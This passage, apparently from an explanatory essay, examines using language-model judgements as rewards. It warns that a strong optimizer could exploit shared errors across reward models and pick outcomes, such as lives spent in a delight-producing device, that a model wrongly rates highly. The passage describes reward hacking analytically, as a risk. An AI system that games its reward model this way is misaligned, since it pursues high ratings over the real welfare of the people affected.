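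Engineers could use a language model's judgement as the reward. But as with other reward models, a system that searched hard for high ratings could find lives that the language model wrongly rated highly. Using several language models and taking the lowest rating would help if they made different mistakes. But companies train them on much of the same text and often on similar human ratings, and Eisenstein's reward models shared errors even when their starting points differed.

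A good everyday explanation also isn't evidence about cases that people haven't settled. Almost everyone who has written about locking people in cells and drugging them thinks it is horrible, so a language model has plenty of text to learn from. Far fewer people have considered a painless device that keeps someone delighted for forty years while they work, raise children and see their friends. The model will answer fluently about that life too, but its answer may depend on how the question is worded, as people's answers about the experience machine did. A strong optimizer could find thousands of such lives and choose the one the model happened to rate highest.
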